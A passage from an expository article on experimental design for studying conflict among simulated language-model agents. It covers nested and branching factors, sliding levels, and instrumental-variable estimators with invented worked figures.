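An experimenter could also study agents with and without a store in separate experiments. Goos and Jones call this approach possible but inefficient. The experiment on agents with a store would still find the 18-point effect of need. The experiment on agents without a store would have only one cell, and its 10% would mean little without a comparison.

Comparing the two experiments afterwards is risky. Suppose the provider updates the language model after the first experiment, and the update lowers conflict by 5 percentage points in every cell. The second experiment's result would be 5% instead of 10%, and depletability would seem to add 9 points instead of 4. Running all three cells over the same period, in random order, avoids this problem.

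A joint experiment also gives more precise estimates of what Hung and colleagues call shared factors, which apply in every branch, such as the wording of the prompt. With 100 episodes per cell, a joint experiment can compare 150 episodes of one wording with 150 of another. An experiment limited to agents with a store can compare only 100 with 100, which makes the variance of the estimate 50% larger. The gain depends on the wording having the same effect in both branches, which a joint experiment can also test.

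Hung and colleagues compare two designs for an experiment with five shared factors and two branches, each with three nested factors. Repeating one design in both branches takes at least 16 runs, while their joint design can take as few as 6. Both are Latin hypercube designs, which spread the runs evenly over the range of each factor.

These minimums are a poor guide to precision. A simple model of this experiment has 13 coefficients: a baseline, one for the branch, six for the nested factors and five for the shared ones. Six runs are too few to estimate them all. Hung and colleagues used 30 runs for their own experiment, in which each simulation took 12 to 24 hours. Their model predicted a cutting force of 81 newtons at the best settings, and a new simulation at those settings gave 79. Their simulator always gives the same output for the same settings, but language-model agents usually don't,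 so experiments on conflict need many repeated runs.

Joint designs can still go wrong if the experimenter balances the shared factors only over the whole experiment. Hung and colleagues show a design that spreads the shared factors evenly overall but gives one branch mostly low values of one factor and the other branch mostly high values. If agents with a store mostly lived in small groups and agents without one mostly lived in large groups, the experimenter could not separate the effect of the store from that of group size.

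Another approach is to work in two stages, first choosing the best level of the branching factor and then varying the nested factors only at that level. Hung and colleagues warn that the first stage can reject the better level because its nested factors were at poor settings. An experimenter looking for causes of conflict could make a similar mistake. Suppose the first stage compares 200 episodes that have no store with 200 that have a store but no need. A rise of 4 points would be well within chance variation. If the experimenter then dropped the store from the study, they would miss the 32%.

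Engineers who tune neural networks have the same kind of problem, because some settings exist only for some types of network. In *A Unified Gaussian Process for Branching and Nested Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2024) give the example of depth, which engineers can choose for a ResNet but not for a MobileNet. They also argue that analysing each combination separately is inefficient and can mislead.

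### When each branch has its own factor

Sometimes each branch has its own nested factor. In another example from Hung and colleagues, a manufacturer prepares circuit boards either by scrubbing them at an adjustable pressure or by treating them with chemicals at an adjustable etching rate. The design puts pressure and etching rate in one column, with levels 1 and 2. Quality might rise with pressure but fall with etching rate, so the design must be able to estimate the interaction between the method and the column.

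Agents on a map might differ in how far their attacks reach, while agents without a map might differ in how much energy sabotage takes. In these invented results, level 2 raises conflict by 6 points for agents on the map and lowers it by 6 for agents without one.

| Branch | Nested factor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Reach of an attack | 1 square: 8% | 3 squares: 14% |
| No map | Energy spent on sabotage | 5 units: 9% | 20 units: 3% |

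The average effect of the column is zero. If the experimenter had called 20 units "level 1" and 5 units "level 2", the average would have been 6, although no agent would have behaved differently. Only the separate effects of reach and of energy spent are worth reporting.

### The older meaning of "nested"

Many textbooks use "nested" in an older sense. O'Reilly's *Nested and Split-Plot Designs* describes a manufacturer that tests the purity of batches of raw material from several suppliers. The batches are nested because each comes from only one supplier, so batch 1 from one supplier has no special connection with batch 1 from another. Every supplier has batches, unlike in Goos and Jones's example, where only one machine has a switch.

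Nested designs and embodiment experiments usually have different aims too. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "nested variation" to mean nested random effects, or sources of noise. A manufacturer might want to know how much purity varies from batch to batch, but wouldn't ask whether being batch 1 improves it. An experimenter who varies how much energy agents need wants to know the effect of that particular change.

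Experiments on conflict often have both kinds of nesting. Energy need is nested within depletability in the newer sense, while agents are nested within runs in the older sense. Lecture notes from Montana State University give the example of machines that each have several heads. If the heads are a random sample, the test for a difference between machines compares that difference with the variation between heads on the same machine, not with the residual error.

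By the same reasoning, one should compare the difference between two worlds with the variation between runs of the same world. Agents in the same run affect one another, so a single quarrel might involve all of them. If the correlation between agents in a run is 0.5, five runs with five agents each provide as much information as 25 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 8 independent agents.

### Nesting the six factors

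Location can also be a branching factor. Co-location can vary only among agents with a location, and contact can vary only among agents that can be co-located. Under the wider definitions of co-location and depletability, a design nested this way contains exactly the 24 possible cells.

| Effect | Compared with | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Location, without co-location | No location | 6 |
| Co-location, given location and no contact | Location only | 6 |
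| Contact, given co-location | Co-location without contact | 6 |
| Depletability, without need | No depletable store | 8 |
| Energy need, given depletability | Depletable store without need | 8 |
| Permanent death | No permanent death | 12 |

The cells in each pair are otherwise identical. For example, the effect of contact is an average over the three energy states and both levels of permanent death. A model with only a baseline and these six effects has seven coefficients. Adding every interaction between the energy, location and death factors brings the total to 24, one for each possible cell. The full nested model therefore requires no rate for a cell that cannot exist, and it avoids the aliasing that comes from leaving out possible cells.

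### Merging a chain into one factor

A simpler option is to treat each chain as a single factor with ordered levels. The energy factor would have level 0 for no depletable store, level 1 for a store without a need and level 2 for a store with a need. If the analysis gives each level its own average, no information is lost, because the averages are still 10, 14 and 32 and the differences between successive levels are still 4 and 18.

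An analyst who treats the levels as numbers and fits a straight line loses information. With equal numbers of episodes at each level, the line rises by 11 points per level and predicts a rate of about 19% for agents with a store but no need, when the true rate is 14%. The estimated slope has only a quarter of the variance of a direct comparison between neighbouring levels, but neither step has the 11-point effect that it estimates. A straight line makes more sense when there is good reason to expect equal steps, or when the only question is whether conflict tends to rise along the chain.

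Factors from different chains have no natural order. *Sliced Latin hypercube designs with both branching and nested factors* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that several branching factors can be treated as one by giving each combination its own level. Location and depletability would then become one factor with four levels. But an agent with a location and no store cannot be ranked as more or less embodied than one with a store and no location, because a count of factors does not provide a scale of embodiment.

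### Sliding levels

A factor can be meaningful at every level of another factor but have a useful range that depends on that level. Hamada and Wu call such factors related. In a chemical reaction, for example, the desirable reaction time gets shorter as the temperature rises. Sliding levels, a technique from the engineer Genichi Taguchi, therefore uses shorter times at higher temperatures. He argued that this avoids bad combinations of settings and eliminates interactions.

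Sliding levels could also help with energy. Suppose some agents use 1 unit per step and others use 10. A supply of 5 units per step would be plenty for the first group but only half of what the second group uses. With sliding levels, each agent could instead get either half of what it uses or all of it.

| Energy used per step | Half supply | Full supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5 units | 1 unit |
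| 10 units | 5 units | 10 units |

If conflict depends only on the fraction supplied, both groups will respond to half supply in the same way, and the interaction between energy use and supply disappears. The interaction may remain if conflict depends on the number of missing units, because half supply leaves one group short by 0.5 units per step and the other by 5.

According to Cheng and colleagues' general condition, sliding can remove the interaction only if the average outcome equals a function of the first factor plus a function of the recentred and rescaled second factor. The experimenter must also choose the right centre and scale, which requires knowing the relationship they are trying to discover.

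Hamada and Wu therefore proposed analysing the sliding factor separately at each level of the other factor, as in a nested design. This gives one estimate of the effect of a fuller supply for agents that use 1 unit and another for agents that use 10. It does not give the effect of energy use at a fixed supply, because the two groups never receive the same amount. Cheng and colleagues point out that it also cannot predict the outcome at an untested level, such as agents that use 5 units.

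Cheng and colleagues propose fitting a smooth equation to both factors when prediction is the goal. But sliding one factor's levels to suit the other makes the two strongly correlated. In a welding experiment they analyse, the weld times were 32, 36 and 40 at the lower pulse rate but 18, 22 and 26 at the higher one. The correlation between pulse rate and weld time is about −0.91. In a model with only these two linear effects, that makes the variance of each estimated effect about 5.6 times what it would be without the correlation. They suggest using the nested analysis to find the important effects and then converting it into a smooth equation for prediction.

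Sliding a factor's levels does not replace nesting where the factor cannot vary. An experimenter can adjust how much energy a hungry agent receives, but agents that can never be without energy have only one level of "energy need".

### Does embodiment as such cause conflict?

Someone might object that conditional effects don't answer the original question of whether having a body makes agents fight. The 18 points apply only to agents that already have a depletable store, and the 4 points only to agents without a need, so neither number measures the effect of embodiment itself.

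The nested design estimates the combined effect of adding both features, which is 4 + 18 = 22 points. This is the effect of adding one kind of body. Embodiment in general has no single effect, because "add a body" could mean adding many different sets of features. The nested design does not cause this ambiguity.

The objection is stronger when someone needs one number for a particular population. An insurer of warehouse robots might not care which feature causes fights. A nested design provides the rates for a weighted average, but the weights have to come from a survey of the robots.

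If the agents' energy supply can fail, the 18-point rise could come from needing energy or from the danger of running out, and this nested design cannot separate the two.

### Nesting a link that the simulator made

Under the narrower definition of a depletable store, the robot on guaranteed mains power needs energy but has no such store. An experimenter who uses that definition but still nests need within the store therefore leaves out a cell that the simulator could run. The table's rate for that cell is also invented.

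| | No depletable store | Depletable store |
|---|---|---|
| No energy need | 10% | 14% |
| Energy need | 11% | 32% |

The nested design would correctly estimate that need adds 18 points among agents with a store, but it would not show that need adds only 1 point when the supply cannot fail. The average effect of need over both levels is now defined too, and equals 9.5 points. An experimenter who called this average undefined would be treating a choice about which conditions to run as a necessity.

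Nesting permanent death within energy need would be the same mistake, and it is easy to make in a simulator where starvation is the only cause of death. It would discard the eight cells that researchers can recover by giving agents a limited lifespan. Those cells could matter a great deal, because agents that need nothing might avoid fights that could kill them, while hungry agents might kill to survive.

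Nesting such a factor can still make sense if editing the simulator takes a lot of work, or if researchers only want to know about agents that need energy. The conditional effect is valid either way. Researchers should label the link as simulator-made when they publish the design, so other laboratories know they could run the missing cells.

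## When can an instrument separate linked factors?

A nested design can compare a world where agents can touch with one where they cannot, but it does not show the effect of an actual touch, because the agents decide whether to touch and quarrelsome ones may do so more often. Running out of energy raises the same problem, since reckless agents may run out more often than careful ones.

An experimenter who controls the code could script contact between two agents. Eberhardt and Scheines call this a structural or "hard" intervention in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, because it alone determines the variable and cuts off the variable's usual causes. A parametric or "soft" intervention changes the variable but leaves those causes in place. For example, if researchers give people an extra $10,000 a year, their incomes rise but still depend on education and family background. Starting two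 agents near each other is also a soft intervention, because it makes contact more likely but lets the agents decide whether to make it.

Scripting removes the influence of temperament, but it shows the effect of a touch that neither agent chose. A language-model agent that reads in its history that it shoved a neighbour might also keep acting like an agent that shoves. To study contact that agents bring about themselves, an experimenter therefore needs a soft intervention and a way to separate the effect of contact from that of temperament. An instrument, which is a randomised variable that shifts a factor and affects the outcome only through that factor, provides a way to separate them.

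### The ratio estimator

In an invented example, an experimenter randomly starts two agents near each other in half of the episodes and far apart in the rest.

| Start | Episodes with contact | Episodes with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 70% | 35% |
| Far | 20% | 20% |
| Difference | 50 points | 15 points |

In half of the episodes, changing the start position changes whether contact occurs. If the start position affects conflict only through contact, the whole rise of 15 percentage points in conflict must come from those episodes. The ratio estimator, often called the Wald estimator, therefore divides the difference in conflict by the difference in contact, which gives 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. Contact then raises the chance of conflict by 30 percentage points in those episodes.

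Random assignment ensures that the start position is unrelated to the agents' temperaments. The ratio also needs three further conditions:

- **Relevance:** the start position changes how often contact occurs.
- **Exclusion:** the start position affects conflict only through contact.
- **Monotonicity:** starting near never prevents a contact that would have occurred from a far start.

Angrist and colleagues showed in 1996 that, under four such conditions, the ratio gives the average effect among "compliers", according to *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026). Here the compliers are the episodes where agents touch if they start near but not if they start far. The next table shows one set of conflict rates that would produce the results above.

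| Type of episode | Share | Conflict, near start | Conflict, far start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents touch wherever they start | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Agents touch only if they start near | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Agents never touch | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The first and last types have the same conflict rate from either start, so they cancel out of the comparison. If we ignored the start position and compared episodes by contact alone, we would find conflict in 49% of episodes with contact and 10% of those without. This 39-point difference is too large an estimate of the effect of contact, because the pairs that always touch are also unusually prone to conflict.

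The 30-point estimate applies only to compliers. It does not measure how contact affects pairs that always find each other, which may be the pairs that worry a safety researcher most. A different starting distance would also change which episodes are compliers, and so might change the estimate.

Monotonicity may fail if agents that start far apart explore and bump into each other, while neighbours keep out of each other's way. Suppose that in 60% of episodes agents make contact only if they start near each other, and contact raises conflict by 20 percentage points. In another 10%, they make contact only if they start far apart, and contact raises conflict by 50 points. Starting near then raises contact by 50 points and conflict by 0.60 × 20 − 0.10 × 50 = 7 points. Dividing 7 by 50 gives an estimated effect of 14 points, which is smaller than either true effect. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax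 Monotonicity* proposes relaxing monotonicity by using two separate encouragements in parallel experiments.

### Competition for the same food

Exclusion is usually the hardest condition to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ineffective drug whose recipients recover more often because of a placebo effect. Giving the drug changes recovery, but not through the drug itself.

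Agents that start near each other may compete for the same food whether or not they touch. If this competition raises conflict by 5 percentage points, contact accounts for only 10 of the 15 points in the example. The true effect among compliers is then 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, and the estimate of 0.30 is too high by 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10.

Dividing by the change in contact makes the bias larger than the food effect. If starting near raised contact by only 5 points, the bias would be 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so the ratio could make it look as if contact always leads to conflict even if it had no effect. An instrument that barely changes contact is therefore risky even in a very large experiment.

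Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that in some common cases exclusion is likely to fail among people whose treatment the instrument does not change. Pairs that never touch are an example of such a group. They account for 30% of episodes, so if competition for food raised conflict only among them, it would have to do so by about 17 points to produce an average of 5. The ratio would include those extra conflicts in the estimated effect of contact among compliers, even though competition for food had not affected any complier.

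A simulator makes this problem easier to fix. The experimenter can give each agent its own food at the same distance from either start. They can also repeat both starts in a version where agents pass through each other. If starting near still raises conflict by 5 points in that version, subtracting those 5 points from the original 15 before calculating the estimate gives the correct 0.20, provided that competition is just as strong when contact is impossible.

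Prompts can be instruments too, but exclusion is often doubtful for them. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by Campbell that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a new belief will still depend on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. A sentence in a prompt likewise shifts what agents assume without fully determining it. In the earlier invented example, describing energy as limited raised belief in permanent death by 50 percentage points and conflict by 14 per 100 episodes. Using the description as an instrument for the belief gives an estimated effect of 14 / 0.50 = 28 conflicts per 100 episodes, while the true effect is 20. The estimate is 8 too high because the energy need adds 4 conflicts by itself, and 4 / 0.50 = 8.

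### Contact brings co-location with it

The experimenter can move the food but cannot make distant agents touch without bringing them together. Under the wide definition of co-location, every episode with contact also has co-location. If closeness affects conflict other than through contact, for instance by letting agents rob each other, an instrument that produces contact by bringing agents together will change conflict through both contact and closeness, so the exclusion restriction necessarily fails.

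The instrument necessarily fails only if closeness also affects conflict by a route other than contact. A programmer could let agents see, speak to and rob one another at any distance. Closeness might then matter only because it permits contact, though the experimenter would still have to check that no other route remained, and the result would apply to that unusual world.

Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention "fat-hand" if it implies correlated interventions on two variables. Economists face a similar difficulty when a treatment and its own result both affect a later outcome. *Instrumental Variables and Causal Mechanisms* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues, 2017) discusses studies which found that imports from low-wage countries harmed Western labour markets and made voters more polarised. Standard instrumental methods can estimate each effect, but not how much of the polarisation resulted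 from the damage to labour markets. The paper proposes a framework for estimating that share. Similarly, a random start position can show that closeness increases both contact and conflict without showing how much of the conflict resulted from contact.

One remedy is to hold co-location fixed and randomise contact within it. For example, all agents could start in adjoining squares with a parcel to deliver. The experimenter asks half of them to place the parcel in their neighbour's hands and the other half to put it down at their neighbour's feet. Both errands require the same closeness, but only one requires a touch. (Handing something over may also seem friendlier than putting it down, so exclusion still needs an argument.)

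An experimenter can also randomise what a touch does. *Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance* describes trials that offer the control group a placebo, so that researchers can see who would have complied and compare compliers directly. In a simulator, neighbouring agents in both groups could tap each other, and the program would notify the tapped agent in one group but not in the other. The experimenter would use the logs to identify which agents tapped someone, then compare conflict after the first tap between the two groups.

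This design assumes that the same kinds of agents tap in both groups, which is reasonable because nothing differs between the groups before the first tap. It also assumes that an unnoticed tap has no effect. If half of the episodes include a tap and the outcome variance is the same with or without one, the direct comparison has half the variance of the ratio estimator. But it estimates the effect of being touched and cannot show whether touching another agent makes an agent more aggressive.

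A second remedy is to use two instruments, such as starting distance and errand. Suppose that agents end up co-located in 80% of episodes if they start near each other and in 20% if they start far apart. Once together, they touch in 90% of cases if their errand is to hand over the parcel, and in 10% if it is to put the parcel down. The table shows the average effect of each instrument in percentage points, with invented figures for conflict.

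| Randomised change | Co-location | Contact | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start near instead of far | +60 | +30 | +12 |
| Hand over the parcel instead of putting it down | 0 | +40 | +8 |

The errand changes only contact, so the effect of contact is 8 / 40 = 0.20. Contact therefore accounts for 30 × 0.20 = 6 of the 12 points from a near start. The other 6 come from co-location, whose effect is 6 / 60 = 0.10. Estimating the effect of contact from the start position alone would give 12 / 30 = 0.40, twice the true effect.

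The calculation assumes that contact and co-location each have the same effect in every episode. If pairs that touch because of the errand react differently from pairs that touch because they started near each other, 6 points is the wrong amount to subtract.

### Instruments in factorial experiments

Political scientists have developed instruments for several factors at once. Blackwell (2017), in *Instrumental Variable Methods for Conditional Effects and Causal Interaction*, asked whether contacting voters more than once makes each contact more or less effective at raising turnout. Voters often do not receive their assigned contact, so he paired each treatment with its own instrument. He analyzed two field experiments and found evidence of a backlash to follow-up contact. Blackwell and Pashley (2023), in *Noncompliance and Instrumental Variables for 2K Factorial Experiments*, extended the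 approach to any number of two-level factors. Picchetti (2026), in *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance*, uses the same assumptions to define and estimate further effects.

For a single factor, Picchetti's estimator is a ratio like the one above. For two factors, it uses results from all four possible assignments. It takes the effect of one assignment when the other is on, subtracts its effect when the other is off, and divides this difference-in-differences by a corresponding difference in uptake, meaning how often units actually receive the treatments.

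These methods depend on an assumption called treatment exclusion. If D_k records whether a unit actually receives factor k, and z_1 to z_K are the assignments for all K factors, the assumption is

D_k(z_1, …, z_K) = D_k(z_k).

Under this assumption, uptake of one factor depends only on its own assignment. It differs from the ordinary exclusion condition, which concerns the outcome. Combined with monotonicity, the assumption leaves only units that always take a factor, never take it or comply with its assignment. Two factors therefore give 3² = 9 combined types. Without restrictions there would be 256, far too many to distinguish with four assignments.

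Treatment exclusion is plausible for many pairs of factors. For example, a voter's decision to answer the phone might not depend on whether the campaign also sends a letter. But treatment exclusion cannot hold in the same way for contact and co-location. Suppose the experimenter randomises the start position and the parcel errand, and episodes are too short for some pairs to meet if they start far apart. Those pairs are compliers for co-location, because they are together if and only if they start near each other.

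When such a pair starts far apart, the agents cannot touch, whatever their errand. Treatment exclusion requires the errand to have the same effect on contact when they start near, so they could not touch then either. No pair could therefore comply with both assignments, but these methods use pairs that do to estimate how the two factors interact. Either the assumption is false or there are no such pairs, and a larger experiment would not change that.

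The methods could still estimate the effect of contact among pairs that would be together from either start. A nested design estimates this kind of conditional effect.

### Can weaker assumptions help?

*Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (Kormos, Lieli and Huber, 2023) allows the assignment of one treatment to affect uptake of another. It defines "joint compliers" as units that take a treatment only if both instruments are on. One example is a married couple who agree to use an antidepressant for one spouse and an educational programme for the other only if the experimenter offers both. Pairs of agents that touch only when they start near each other and also have the hand-over errand behave like joint compliers.

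Kormos and colleagues also describe a simple test, in which the experimenter checks whether units assigned to one treatment take it up at a different rate when they are also assigned to the other. If agents with the hand-over errand touch in 60% of episodes after a near start but only 5% after a far start, joint compliers must exist. A negative difference would mean there are "cross-defiers", which abandon one treatment when offered another. A zero difference is consistent with treatment exclusion but does not prove it, because equal numbers of joint compliers and cross-defiers would cancel out.

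Joint compliers can create a false interaction even between factors that are easy to separate, such as touching and talking. Suppose every agent talks when assigned to, 30% touch whenever assigned to, 20% (the joint compliers) touch only if assigned to both touch and talk, and the rest never touch. Touching raises conflict by 10 points in the first group of touchers and 30 points among the joint compliers, whether or not they talk. The formula of Kormos and colleagues gives the regression's estimated interaction as (0.20 / 0.50) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.08, or 8 points, although the two acts do not interact for any agent.

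Even this more permissive framework does not apply when the link is constitutive. It requires some units to take each treatment when only that treatment's instrument is on, and it assumes that no unit takes a treatment whose instrument is off. Agents kept apart cannot make contact, so the first requirement fails for contact. The regression also includes one column for contact and another for contact combined with co-location, which are identical because contact never occurs without co-location.

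An experimenter can also calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Blackwell and Pashley (2024), in *Bounds on causal effects in 2^K factorial experiments with non-compliance*, study "constant compliers", units that follow their assignment on one factor whatever their assignments on the others. They assume that one combination of the other assignments makes compliance hardest for everyone. They obtain narrower bounds by also assuming a weaker form of treatment exclusion, in which a factor's assignment can affect uptake of other factors only in units where it changes uptake of its own factor.

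The width of the narrower bounds depends on how much compliance varies. If the hand-over errand raises contact by 60 points after a near start and 50 after a far start, these bounds extend 10 points either side of the central estimate. If it raises contact by only 5 points after a far start, they extend 550 points either side, which is useless because an effect on the probability of conflict can never exceed 100 points. If distant agents can never touch, there are no constant compliers for contact and the calculation divides by zero.

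The same approach works better for co-location. The start position comes first, so it can affect contact through co-location. The errand may have no influence on whether the agents meet. Blackwell and Pashley's main effect averages over the assigned errands, not over actual contact, so their estimate for co-location would include the effect of any contact that co-location makes possible.

### The episode as the unit

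Most of these methods also assume that one unit's assignment does not affect another unit's uptake or outcome. Agents in the same episode violate this assumption. If one agent touches another, both have been in contact, so an agent's contact depends on its neighbour's instructions as well as its own. One agent's theft may also start a fight between two others.

The usual solution is to assign start positions to whole episodes and record one outcome per episode, such as whether any conflict occurred. Agents may then influence one another freely within an episode, but the episodes must stay independent, which requires clearing the agents' memories between them.

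In the start-position example, 200 episodes from each start would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.46 around the estimate of 0.30. Entering each episode twice, once for each agent, would shrink the interval to about 0.19 to 0.41, but the extra rows would contain no new information, because both agents in an episode have the same start, contact and conflict.

To study influence between two agents, researchers can treat the pair as the unit and randomise the instructions to each member. Kormos and colleagues set up their framework this way, with an outcome that may belong to either member or to the pair. For instance, an experimenter could test whether telling one agent to approach makes the other more aggressive. Five agents in an episode can influence one another in many more ways, and randomising whole episodes is simpler.

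### Which links suit an instrument?

Instruments are most useful when agents' own choices link a factor to the outcome, as they do for contact. Opportunities do not need an instrument because the experimenter can assign them directly.

When the simulator's code links two factors, it is usually better to edit the code before using an instrument. For example, if a program deletes agents that run out of energy, randomising starting energy would change both how often agents run out and how many die permanently. To prevent this, the experimenter could first change the code so that agents that run out can restart.

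Even then, starting energy may be a poor instrument because agents can anticipate running out and act before it happens. Suppose a low start raises the share of episodes in which an agent runs out by 50 percentage points and the share with conflict by 15. The estimated effect of running out on conflict is the ratio, 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. But if 10 of the 15 points come from agents that rob others in time to avoid running out, the effect of running out is only 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The experimenter could instead empty an agent's energy store without warning at a random moment. This hard intervention needs no ratio, although sudden depletion may affect agents differently from a slow decline.

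Soft interventions can also help to find which variables affect which others, before the effects are measured. Eberhardt and Scheines show that eight variables may require seven experiments if each experiment intervenes on only one variable, whether the interventions are hard or soft. If an experiment can change several variables independently at once, four experiments are enough with hard interventions and one is enough with soft ones. These results assume no feedback and no hidden common causes, and they ignore sampling error. The single soft experiment also relies on more demanding statistical tests, so it needs more data than the number of experiments suggests. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) likewise describes soft interventions as more useful for finding causal structure than for measuring effects.

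Contact and co-location do not meet the requirement for independent changes, just as they fail Woodward's test of independent fixability. Agents must be together to make contact, so an instrument can estimate the effect of contact only among agents that are already together.
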